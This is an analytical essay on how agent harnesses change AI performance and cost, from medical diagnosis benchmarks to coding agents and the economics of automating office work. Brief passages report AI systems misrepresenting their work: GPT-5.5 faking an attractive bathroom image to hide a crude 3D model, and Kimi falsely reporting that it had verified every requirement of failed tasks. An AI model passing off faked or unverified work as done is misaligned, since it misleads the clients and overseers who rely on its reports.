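Diagnosis is difficult for a harness because nobody can check the answer when the doctor has to decide. The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is meant to help by organising how a model collects information. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version and the test built for it.

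The test uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A separate model with the full case file reveals a finding only when the system specifically requests it. If the file doesn't contain the answer, this model makes up a plausible one, because replying "not available" would reveal that the request didn't lead toward the diagnosis. Another model grades the diagnosis, and the researchers add up the cost of the visits and tests.

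In MAI-DxO, a single model plays five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely conditions and updates their probabilities after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser selects up to three tests that would best distinguish between those conditions. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper ways to get the same information, and Dr. Checklist checks for invalid test names and contradictions. The panel then decides whether to ask, test or diagnose.

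This structure is meant to order tests whose results would change the diagnosis. A brain scan of a confused patient can't help choose between the two leading explanations if it would look normal under both. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working alone, settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In MAI-DxO, the same model considered poisons that a patient could find in a hospital and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, tests confirmed it, and the total cost was $795.

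Microsoft published new results in *Science* in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO was right in 83.2% of the hard cases, against 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, it scored 80.3% against 46.8%. To find out what the harness added, though, the comparison has to be with the same model working alone. Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) and Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* give those figures, shown here beside the earlier result for o3:

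| Cases | Model | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 2025 study | o3 | 78.6%, $7,850 | 81.9%, $4,735 |
| Hard, 2026 study | GPT-5 | 78.9%, $8,400 | About 83%, $5,400 |
| Hard, 2026 study | GPT-5.5 | 72% | Nearly 87% |
| Hard, 2026 study | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | Nearly 69% |
| Emergency, 2026 study | GPT-5.5 | About 85% | About 85% |

The dollar figures are estimates of what the patient's visits and tests would cost. Running the model cost about 15 cents a case in the 2025 study.

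With GPT-5, the MAI-DxO harness beat the physicians on the hard cases by about 47 points, but GPT-5 alone would have beaten them by about 43, so the harness provided only about a tenth of the lead. Its larger contribution was to cut the cost of testing by more than a third, which might matter more to a hospital than four points of accuracy. With GPT-5.5, the harness added about 15 points. GPT-5.5 did worse than the older GPT-5 alone but better in the harness, so a hospital that compared the two models without a harness would have chosen the wrong one.

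The models working alone had only a short, basic prompt. A better prompt might have produced some of the same gain without a simulated panel of five doctors. MAI-DxO also has no independent check, since one model plays every part. In the 2025 study, Nori and colleagues raised o3's accuracy to 85.5% by running several panels separately and having another panel choose the best diagnosis. This increased the cost of testing to $7,184, almost as much as with o3 alone.

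On the emergency cases, the harness added almost nothing. A Microsoft spokesperson told reporters that gains naturally shrink as models approach the highest possible score. That limit may be well below 100%. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records and corrected the listed diagnosis in 13. If the other records contained errors at the same rate, a perfect diagnostician would agree with the listed answers only about 82% of the time. The limit would be higher if the clinicians chose doubtful records to review. Still, the test may have had little room to show an improvement, so its results are only weak evidence that the harness doesn't help with emergency cases.

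The comparison with physicians also favors the whole system, because the generalists in the study worked alone, whereas a hospital would normally refer such hard cases to specialists. The journal's cases included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who had none. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that Microsoft plans to test the system with consenting patients at a Boston hospital, alongside their standard treatment.

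### Expressing the gain in training compute

It is hard to compare four points on diagnosis with 28 points on research questions, or to compare either with the benefit of a larger training run. Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common unit in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Their compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the added technique. If P(C) is the score of a model trained with compute C, and $P_h(C)$ is its score with a harness, the gain g is the number for which

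$P(gC)=P_h(C)$

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" reviews published results for tools, prompting methods, scaffolding, methods for choosing among several answers, and training on generated data. On the benchmarks where researchers had tried them, most of these techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. The techniques were also cheap, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

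If effective compute grows 27-fold a year, a fivefold improvement from application engineering equals about six months of waiting for better models, and a twentyfold improvement equals about eleven months. On these figures, a good harness lets a company do something months before a new model could do it alone. That is useful, but it is not a reason to expect applications to get decades ahead of the laboratories.

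The conversion is rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the gains from different techniques may overlap, so multiplying them could greatly exaggerate the total. The unit also leaves out run-time compute. A harness that makes twenty attempts at each task might match a much larger model, but the company has to pay for those attempts on every task.

The gain also depends heavily on the task. A calculator can help a model multiply ten-digit numbers as much as an enormous amount of extra training compute would, but it doesn't help a model write a letter of condolence. Qian and colleagues' best harness took GPT-5.4-mini well past GPT-5.4, so on those questions it helped more than all the additional training behind the larger model. On Microsoft's emergency cases, the gain from MAI-DxO was equivalent to almost no extra training compute.

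For some tasks, no amount of extra training compute can match the gain from adding a tool. A model trained before last Tuesday has no record of what a wholesaler ordered that day, but a tool that searches the order records can retrieve it in a second.

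## Whether engineering gains last when the next model arrives

A tool for searching a company's order records will stay useful however good models become. But much of a harness only makes up for a weakness in one model that the next may not have. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it took to be its context limit. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that engineers fixed this by having the harness clear the context and start a fresh agent. The resets became "dead weight" with Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have the habit.

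A separate Anthropic essay on building whole applications describes a harness that a newer model made partly unnecessary. The harness had a planner, a builder and a tester, and with Opus 4.5 the builder worked on one feature at a time. Opus 4.6 could work coherently for over two hours without this structure, so the engineer removed it. The tester also became a waste of money on jobs the newer model could do reliably alone, but it still found serious faults on harder ones. When the system built a music program, in about four hours and for $124, the tester found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. The engineer concluded that better models don't reduce the work for useful harnesses but shift it to harder tasks.

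The arithmetic of reliability supports both sides. Take again the checker that catches 80% of wrong steps and allows one retry for each:

| Success per step | Steps in the task | Success without the checker | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | Almost 0% | 2% |
| 98% | 50 | 36% | 81% |
| 99.8% | 50 | 90% | 98% |
| 99.8% | 500 | 37% | 82% |

If a new model makes a tenth as many errors, the checker's benefit on the 50-step task drops from over 40 points to about 8. On a task ten times as long, the benefit is again over 40 points. A very weak model gains almost nothing, because it fails with or without the checker. A harness should therefore help most with tasks at the edge of what a model can do, and if a company keeps giving its agent the same task, the benefit should fade as models improve.

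### Ten models in two harnesses

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, looked for this pattern in software engineering. They first compared results on the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst harnesses running the same model were as much as 19.4 points apart, and the best and worst Claude models in the same harness were 22.8 points apart. Because these are gaps between extremes, they depend on which systems people submitted, but they suggest that the choice of harness and the choice of model matter about equally.

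The leaderboard also shows the benefit shrinking. OpenHands, an elaborate harness, beat the minimal mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. Some shrinkage is inevitable as scores rise, since fewer failures remain to fix, but OpenHands also eliminated a smaller share of the minimal harness's failures, 29% with the older model and 16% with the newer one. Guo and colleagues report an even smaller gap with the later Claude Opus 4.5, where mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of code, scored 76.8% and OpenHands scored 77.6%.

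In their own experiments, Hu and colleagues paired five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models with mini-SWE-agent and with OpenCode, a full coding product, and tested them on three benchmarks. SWE-bench Pro consists of bugs whose fixes usually require changing a few files. In ProgramBench, the agent must recreate a whole program from scratch, but it can run the original to see how it behaves. GitTaskBench contains varied tasks that use existing code projects.

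On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. That drop is only ten bugs in a sample of 300, so it could easily be due to chance. With DeepSeek, OpenCode's benefit rose and then fell, as the arithmetic predicts. It hardly helped the early reasoning model R1, helped the middle models more, and led by just 0.6 points with the strongest, V4-Pro.

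On the two more open-ended benchmarks, the pattern reversed. Weaker models did no better in OpenCode than in the minimal harness, and only stronger ones could use it well. On ProgramBench, only the newest models consistently benefited. Hu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Fixing a bug follows a fairly standard procedure, while recreating a program can take tens of thousands of lines of code. Developers may also have trained their models heavily on bug-fixing tasks like those in SWE-bench, which would leave less for a harness to add. (Hu and colleagues switched off the models' long reasoning and cut ProgramBench's limit from 1,000 steps to 300, so the turning points might fall elsewhere in normal use.)

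Starace found some support for the reversal outside programming. He had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. On the easier research questions, the weakest Claude model did have the largest gap between harnesses, at 23 points. On the harder ones, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model in the study, had the largest gap. But if runs affected by the software defect count as failures, the weakest model has the largest gap on these questions too, at 20 points.

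### Which components helped

To find out where the gains came from, Hu and colleagues added five components to mini-SWE-agent, first one at a time and then all together. They tested the results on all 200 ProgramBench tasks with the strongest model from each family. The table shows changes in the score, in points, relative to mini-SWE-agent alone:

| Harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
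| With tools for finding, reading and editing files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| With subagents designed for this kind of task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| With context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| With all five components | +7.37 | +6.21 |
| OpenCode | +8.80 | +7.34 |
| Claude Code | +9.45 | +7.62 |

Planning helped a little, and stored procedures helped DeepSeek more than Qwen. Context compression cut the text sent to the models by 54% and 77%, but it probably discarded requirements that the agent needed later. Subagents that studied the original program, compared its behaviour with the copy's and reviewed the final work gave the largest gain of any single component. However, subagents with the general roles of a software team, such as architecture design and test generation, lowered the score.

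With the better harness, the agent ran fewer experiments on one program and more on another, and passed more tests on both. When recreating the data-processing program jq, the agent in the minimal harness ran 133 experiments on the original and passed 25% of the tests. With all five components, it ran 43 experiments and passed 68%. On a calendar program, the agent was too hasty in the minimal harness, running 3 experiments and passing 62% of the tests. With all five components, it ran 45 and passed 75%.

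Five fairly simple components recovered about four-fifths of Claude Code's advantage over the minimal harness. This suggests that a company could build a good harness of its own without much difficulty, but also that it would have trouble keeping competitors from copying it.

### Frontier models and very small ones

The harnesses that laboratories sell can also fail to beat simple ones. METR (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex with its own general-purpose harnesses, using its measure of how long a task AI can complete, and repeated the comparison on many random resamples of the data. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's basic loop in 50.7% of the resamples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's harness in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens hardly changed its result.

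This comparison is somewhat unfair to the products because people normally check on Claude Code and Codex as they work, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to respond. Still, the test suggests that elaborate instructions and to-do lists add little when a strong model works alone on well-specified tasks.

The harness still seems to matter for frontier models. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of 63 hard command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 57% of them in OpenHands but only 30% in PI, a minimal harness, while GPT-6 Astra solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI. Opus therefore led by 8 points in one harness and trailed by 30 in the other. The study ran each task only once per combination of model and harness, so small differences mean little,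 but a 38-point swing is hard to dismiss.

One cause was that PI sets no time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes can use up the whole run. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most commands and did well in PI. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, lost a task there because an image-editing program waited indefinitely for an instruction to close. Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, but that harness stops commands after five minutes, and Kimi then diagnosed the timeout and completed the task. A harness's time limit can therefore decide whether a model completes a task, but only if the model doesn't set its own.

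Very small models depend on the harness even more. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) compared their own harness, Mingbird, with four others on 18 tasks, using models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. With the smallest model, Mingbird averaged 0.664 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best of the other four averaged 0.186. With the largest model, the averages were 0.968 and 0.893.

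Mingbird's lead over the best rival therefore shrank as models grew. But the gap between the best and worst of the five harnesses widened, from 0.65 to 0.82, mainly because mini-SWE-agent requires a reply format that these small models rarely managed. At the top of the range, Mingbird and one rival both scored perfectly on eight tasks, so those tasks could no longer show a difference between them. Wang and Huang conclude that they can't tell from their data whether the harness matters more or less as models grow.

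The data are clearer about what kept the smallest model working. In one rival harness, it sent a directory-listing command 274 times, nearly always in the same form, and failed every time until its context was full. Mingbird blocks repeated actions like this. Switching off one of its rules against repetition lowered the model's score by 0.411 points, and on eight tasks the model then produced none of the required files. Switching off all six completion checks had no statistically clear effect at any model size, which weakens the case Wang and Huang made for the checks with their earlier experiment. Stronger models rarely repeat a failing command hundreds of times, so the most valuable part of this harness is probably one of the first that a better model would make unnecessary.

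### Training models to work in any harness

Developers can teach a model some skills that a harness would otherwise have to support. The obvious method is RL inside a harness, but a model that trains in only one harness can overfit to it. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent this by varying the harness during training.

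They divided a harness into five parts: the instructions, the tools, the way it presents results, its handling of context and the procedure it imposes. They made three versions of each part. One version of the tools, for example, had meaningless names and came with decoys that did nothing. This gave 3⁵, or 243, possible harnesses. Bai and colleagues trained in just 18 of them, which they chose so that any two versions of different parts appeared together exactly twice. For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the success rates on one benchmark of office-style tasks were:

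| Harness used for the test | After training in one harness | After training in 18 |
|---|---|---|
| The original harness | 59.8% | 59.6% |
| Combinations not used in training | 48.1% | 58.6% |
| Claude Code | 46.0% | 49.6% |

A model trained in one harness lost almost 12 points when the harness changed. Training in 18 harnesses reduced that drop to one point and lowered the score in the original harness by only 0.19 points. The models improved most at keeping track of their progress, following the required procedure and recovering from errors. The choice of harnesses also mattered, since training a smaller model in the chosen 18 worked better than training it in all 243 with the same budget.

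The result in Claude Code is more modest. The untrained model scored 37.6% there, so ordinary training in a single harness had already produced about 70% of the total gain. Training in 18 harnesses made the model transfer better between them, but it still scored 10 points lower in Claude Code than in the original harness.

Training could also make one harness less useful relative to another. Li and colleagues cite a training system called Polar, which raised one model's score by 22.6 points in Codex but by only 0.6 in Qwen Code, the harness from the model's own developer. The developer had presumably already trained the model to use Qwen Code well.

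Some faults are still much easier to fix in the harness. An engineer can add a time limit to a command in minutes, without a training run. Judgement about whether work is finished is harder to add this way. Li and colleagues examined 45 tasks that Kimi failed in openJiuwen. In 35 of them, the agent ended by reporting that it had verified every requirement. The harness had usually prompted it to check again, but the agent reused its own faulty test. Training might help, though Li and colleagues haven't tried it.

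### Models that write their own harnesses

Models can also take over parts of the engineer's job, such as deciding what the model reads. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes letting Opus 4.6 write code that filtered its tool results before they entered its context. This raised its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, from 45.3% to 61.6%. The model can write a new filter whenever it needs one, so an engineer doesn't have to write one for each kind of page.

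A more ambitious approach is to let a model redesign the whole harness. Usually, one model attempts a set of tasks, another reads the records of those attempts and changes the harness, and the cycle repeats (*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, 2026). *Meta-Harness* (2026) reports that such a search takes a few hours and has beaten hand-built agents on Terminal-Bench 2. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an earlier system that raised the score on that benchmark from 69.7% to 77.0% in ten rounds. The resulting harness also did well on SWE-bench Verified while using 12% fewer tokens.

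Results on the tasks used in the search can be misleading, because the new harness may contain tricks that work only on those tasks. *HarnessCompass* (2026) identifies this as one of the main weaknesses of the approach. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), GPT-5.4 improved a harness using all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, so tests with other tasks and other models are more convincing. Success on SWE-bench Verified is encouraging, but that benchmark also covers programming and is scored automatically. The search needs a score to optimize, and a company may not have one for qualities such as the tact of a letter to a supplier.

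Weak models can also make bad harnesses for themselves. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), a model reviewed each of its own proposed steps before carrying it out. Compared with a harness made of ordinary code, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 1 point and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 4, but lowered a much weaker Qwen model's by 12. The Qwen model replaced two-thirds of the steps it reviewed, often for the worse. Even with a capable model, each run took about 2.4 times as long as in mini-SWE-agent.

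If models keep getting better at building harnesses, harnesses could remain valuable while the skill of building them by hand becomes less valuable. That would fit Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson*, since search by a general model would replace human design. But engineers still write most harnesses, and someone has to give the model access to a company's records and decide what it may do without permission.

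### When the smaller model is cheaper

A harness may be worth keeping even when a better model would make it unnecessary, because the better model may cost more to run. Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and that noticing and clearing up a failure costs f. If a company keeps trying until it succeeds, the average cost of a success is

$\frac{c+(1-p)f}{p}$

Suppose a large model costs $1 an attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while a small one costs 10 cents and succeeds 60% of the time. The small model is cheaper per success as long as each failure costs less than $1.70. If a better harness raises the small model's success rate to 80% at the same price, that threshold rises to $7.10. Rejecting a program that fails its tests costs almost nothing, but investigating a wrong payment could easily take more than $7 of an employee's time.

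The harness can change the price as much as the model does. In Li and colleagues' tests on Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 a task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek's harness, yet it solved more tasks in PI. Each solved task cost about $8 in PI and $38 in DeepSeek's harness, which called the model more than four times as often. On Starace's harder questions, the cheapest combination of model and harness was also the most accurate.

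A good harness can sometimes make up for a weaker model. On TUA-Bench, a test of general computer tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 62.6% in its best harness, while Claude Opus 5 scored about 58% in its two worst. But on Terminal-Bench 4, no harness got DeepSeek above 10%, while GPT-6 Astra scored at least 49% in all of them. At those rates, a company would need at least five times as many attempts with DeepSeek to get the same number of successes, and many of the tasks might never succeed. A company can therefore save money by using a smaller model mainly on work that the model can nearly do already. A strong model can design the harness for that work once, as in Qian and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5.4-mini, and the company then pays only for the small model.

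Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, argues that developers should put more effort into this kind of saving and less into scaling. He compares language models with airliners, which many people in the 1960s expected to keep getting faster. Boeing treated the 747 as secondary to its supersonic project, but sixty years later airliners still look much like the 747, because crossing the Atlantic in half the time wasn't worth the much higher cost. The cost of training frontier models grows about fivefold each year, so Raffel expects that further improvement will at some point stop being worth the money too.

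Raffel thinks that models have already reached this point for many tasks. Someone who wants a taco recipe doesn't need a model that can settle open problems in mathematics. He describes how the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude Fable to fix a small visual bug. The model built a system for running the application and taking screenshots, then changed two lines. Raffel suspects that a weaker model with the right tools would have done the job better. He adds that algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance.

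This argument is strong for routine work, where a company gains nothing from ability it doesn't use. The comparison with airliners is weaker for research. A faster flight saves a passenger a few hours, but a model that speeds up AI research could make later models better and cheaper, including the small ones. Without a larger model, developers could keep making today's abilities cheaper for years, but they would have no better teacher model from which to distil new abilities.

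## From working systems to economic change

Suppose the wholesaler's invoice agent works: it checks 300 invoices overnight for a few dollars and rarely makes a mistake. The wholesaler still sells the same number of boxes. To gain anything, the company has to trust the agent enough to stop paying a clerk for the same checks, and then find the clerk other work that customers will pay for.

### Obstacles inside the firm

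Access to data often causes the first delay. A company's orders may be in a twenty-year-old accounting program that no other software can query, and its delivery records may be on paper in the warehouse. An engineer has to connect these sources, and somebody has to decide which records the agent may read, since the accounting database probably also contains salaries and bank details.

Much of what the clerk knows isn't in any record. For example, one supplier always sends a few boxes short in December and makes up the difference in January. An agent that had perfect access to the database but didn't know this would accuse the supplier of overcharging every winter.

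Liability is harder to solve with engineering. If an agent pays a false invoice, the wholesaler, the firm that built the harness and the laboratory that trained the model may each think another should bear the loss. Until a contract or a court settles the matter, a cautious company will have a person approve every payment, which brings back some of the cost the agent removed. Someone also has to reorganise the work around the agent. If the manager still signs letters to suppliers only once a fortnight, the company won't get its money back any sooner.

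Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that developers mostly have to solve such problems separately for each kind of work, even when the model is general. When they wrote in 2025, nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel, a task that seems trivial for a person. They suspect that people who disagree about whether a model is close to AGI are often picturing different jobs, because the gap between ability and usefulness varies so much across fields.

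AI companies employ engineers, usually called forward-deployed engineers, to do this work inside customers' firms. If the laboratories with the best models still have to send people to install them, the models can't yet do all of that work.

### When a person can stop checking

The cost of errors can keep people in a job long after a model does most of it well. Infante's *When will AI transform the economy* gives the example of a firm that translates books. A human translator costs $60 an hour and takes 300 hours to translate a book of 5,000 sentences, for a total of $18,000. Machine translation costs almost nothing, but checking it takes 100 hours, plus the time to redo any wrong sentences. If the firm publishes the machine's version unchecked, each wrong sentence costs it $50 in lost future business.

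If the machine gets a share a of the sentences right, the cost of a book in dollars is

$\text{checked}=6{,}000+18{,}000(1-a)\qquad \text{unchecked}=250{,}000(1-a)$

| Machine accuracy | Translator alone | Machine, with a translator checking | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $18,000 | $15,000 | $125,000 |
| 90% | $18,000 | $7,800 | $25,000 |
| 97% | $18,000 | $6,540 | $7,500 |
| 99% | $18,000 | $6,180 | $2,500 |
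| 99.9% | $18,000 | $6,018 | $250 |

The machine starts to save money once it gets somewhat more than a third of the sentences right. From there up to about 97.4%, the cheapest choice is to have a translator check its work, and the labour needed for each book falls gradually from 300 hours to about 108. Above that level, it drops to zero. A long period of modest savings therefore comes before an abrupt change, which may be why impressive models have had little effect on the economy.

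If an error costs $1,000 instead of $50, as it might in the instructions for a medicine, the firm should keep its translators until accuracy reaches about 99.88%. Self-driving cars are a real example. Infante notes that Waymo completed demonstration drives in 2010 but needed about fifteen more years to reach an error rate low enough to remove the safety driver.

During the long middle period, the firm might hire more translators. At 90% accuracy a book takes 130 hours of labour, so the firm would need more translators if lower prices brought it more than 2.3 times as many books. After the switch, extra demand no longer helps translators.

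The example simplifies real work by treating all errors as equally serious and assuming that the translator catches every one. A translator who finds one bad sentence in forty will probably start to miss some, which makes checking less useful, so the switch happens earlier. Across a whole economy, the drop would also be more gradual, because different tasks would reach it at different times.

### The Remote Labor Index

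Benchmarks made of short, tidy tasks provide little evidence about when clients would accept a machine's work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a test from jobs that freelancers had already done. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers, bought samples of their past work and added some projects from other sources. After they discarded unsuitable projects, 240 remained, in fields such as architecture, game development, animation, product design and data analysis. Each consists of the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the means were 28.9 hours and $633.

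An AI agent gets the brief and the files and must produce the finished work. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects, or six. Those six were worth $1,720 of the almost $144,000 total, so it succeeded mostly on cheap ones. Many of the failures were basic. About 36% of the agents' deliverables were incomplete, and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. In one typical failure, an agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

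In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gave that model's rate as 41.3%, or about 99 projects. The scores in between come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* and from Anthropic:

| Reported | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, in Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
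| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

This is a remarkable rise for thirteen months, but the projects were unusually favourable to agents. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, teamwork and anything that required talking to the client, and they made sure each brief contained all the necessary information. A freelance project therefore presents few of the obstacles the wholesaler faces, such as having to know which supplier sends too few boxes in December.

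The tests also showed that the work is hard to check. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent that opened the files and examined them as a client would. The agent ranked the models in roughly the right order, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people had passed 6.3%. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its real 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right software. Many clients couldn't do that either, so a company that replaces its designers may lose the people who could tell whether the designs are good.

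### Better models or better software

The agents behind the later scores had much better harnesses and larger budgets than those of October 2025. The spending limit per project rose from $30 to $50 by mid-2026, or to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. The newer agents ran in Claude Code or Codex and could operate more than thirty professional programs on a full desktop for up to 24 hours. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety says adding the second agent improved the results, but doesn't say by how much.

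Claude's score rose from 4.2% with Opus 4.6 to 8.3% with Opus 4.8, but the model, the harness and the budget all changed, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. The 2025 study tested one model, GPT-5, in two harnesses. It scored 1.7% (four projects) in a command-line harness and 0.8% (two projects) in one that worked through the screen, a difference of only two projects.

Comparisons between models tested under similar conditions are more useful. In mid-2026, Fable 5 scored 7.5 points more than Opus 4.8 with the same harness, although Fable 5's larger budget may have helped. Fable 5.2 then scored 23.4 points more than Fable 5.1. If Anthropic tested those two in the same way, the improvement in the model produced 60% of the total rise since October 2025.

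The harness still matters, because the model and the harness depend on each other. Even a very capable model can't deliver a 3D design without a program to make one, and a weak model with thirty professional programs will mostly produce bad designs. Fable 5.2 might score far below 41.3% in the harness of October 2025. To separate the two contributions, somebody would have to test Fable 5.2 in that harness and a 2025 model in the newest one. A large part of the gain would probably come from the combination, as it did with training methods that help only at scale.

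Credit for the model also isn't the same as credit for pretraining, since the automation rate reflects Anthropic's RL as well.

Work inside an organisation is harder than a self-contained project. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The models had to gather the context themselves. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the available marks. In February, one of Epoch AI's researchers had tried to automate his own job and AI failed every task, so this is a lot of progress in eight months. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. These tasks are still in the long middle period described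 in the translation example, where a person has to check and finish the work.

### Whether task data would be enough

Sholto Douglas, who works on RL at Anthropic, made an especially bold claim for the application route in a May 2025 interview with Patel. He said existing algorithms could automate white-collar work, even if algorithms stopped improving, as long as developers collected enough of the right data. His colleague Trenton Bricken, who joined the interview, thought this would be worth the money even if developers had to teach the model each task separately. Douglas considered a "drop-in white collar worker" very likely within two years and almost certain within five.

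When Patel asked what this would involve, Douglas imagined pretraining a model on recordings of people's screens while they worked. The model would then start RL with a rough idea of how each job is done. This would help because the easiest results to score, such as whether a website makes money, often come at the end of a long job, and a model that never gets that far has no successes to learn from.

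The potential savings from automating office work are large compared with the likely cost of training data. In *You Better Mechanize*, Zvi quotes an estimate that US wages total about $18 trillion a year. The estimate comes from Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces for RL and counts Douglas among its investors. Suppose that office workers earn half of this, and that good data for each of 500 office occupations costs $1 billion. The data would then cost $500 billion in total, which is less than three weeks of those workers' pay.

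Collecting the data might still take too long. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that automating the full economy with today's algorithms would take a huge amount of data, but argues that AI progress could accelerate anyway because automated research would find algorithms that need less. This argument may be right, but it abandons the most interesting part of Douglas's claim, that better algorithms aren't necessary.

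Some data also arrives slowly. If a sales plan takes three months to succeed or fail, a model can try many plans in parallel, but it has to wait three months to learn from any of them. Douglas accepted that progress in biology would depend partly on how fast cells grow. Bricken answered that people break a long task into parts and practise the difficult ones, and that models could do this too once they had learned the basics. This seems reasonable for preparing a tax return, where the parts have right answers, but it helps less with a sales plan, because only customers can show which part was wrong.

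Nobody has tested the claim cleanly, because algorithms have kept improving since 2025. The low scores on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 don't refute it, because those models hadn't had anything like the training Douglas described. The claim is hard to refute because its supporters can always blame a failure on missing data. The limited evidence suggests he was right about the importance of data. The 2025 agents did best at writing, code, images and audio, which are abundant on the internet. Douglas made a similar point about robots, which he thought lagged behind software mainly because no collection of human movements matches the internet's stock of public code. But he attributed AI's strength in software partly to how easy code is to check, and recordings of office work wouldn't make the results of that work any easier to check.

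His argument is most convincing for tasks that thousands of firms do in much the same way, because one collection of data can serve all of them. It is weaker for the knowledge that makes the wholesaler's clerk useful. Only one firm has that knowledge, there may be only three or four examples of it, and it goes out of date when the supplier changes its habits. The harness can store some of it as notes, but somebody has to notice it and write it down first. Even if a model could do every office job, the question of who is liable for its mistakes would remain.

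### Two ways to calculate the gain in output

Suppose that AI cuts the cost of certain tasks by 30%, and that these tasks account for 20% of the economy's output. The saving is

$0.30\times 0.20=0.06$

so the same workers and machines can produce about 6% more. If this takes ten years, it adds about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* cites forecasts on either side of this figure, of about 0.1 points a year from the economist Daron Acemoglu and 1.5 from Goldman Sachs. US output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, so a 6% gain is equivalent to about three years of ordinary growth. It would be welcome, but nobody would compare it to the industrial revolution.

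That method works for small savings. For large ones, the result depends on whether more of one task can make up for less of another. In the extreme case, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions. If each unit of output takes 80 hours of work that AI can do and 20 hours that it can't, and AI does its 80 hours at no cost, the same workforce can produce five times as much. Further improvement in AI at those tasks can't raise output any higher, because each unit still needs 20 hours of human work.

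If a share ρ of the work stays with people and AI makes the rest λ times as productive, output rises by a factor of

$\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{\lambda}\right)^{-1}$

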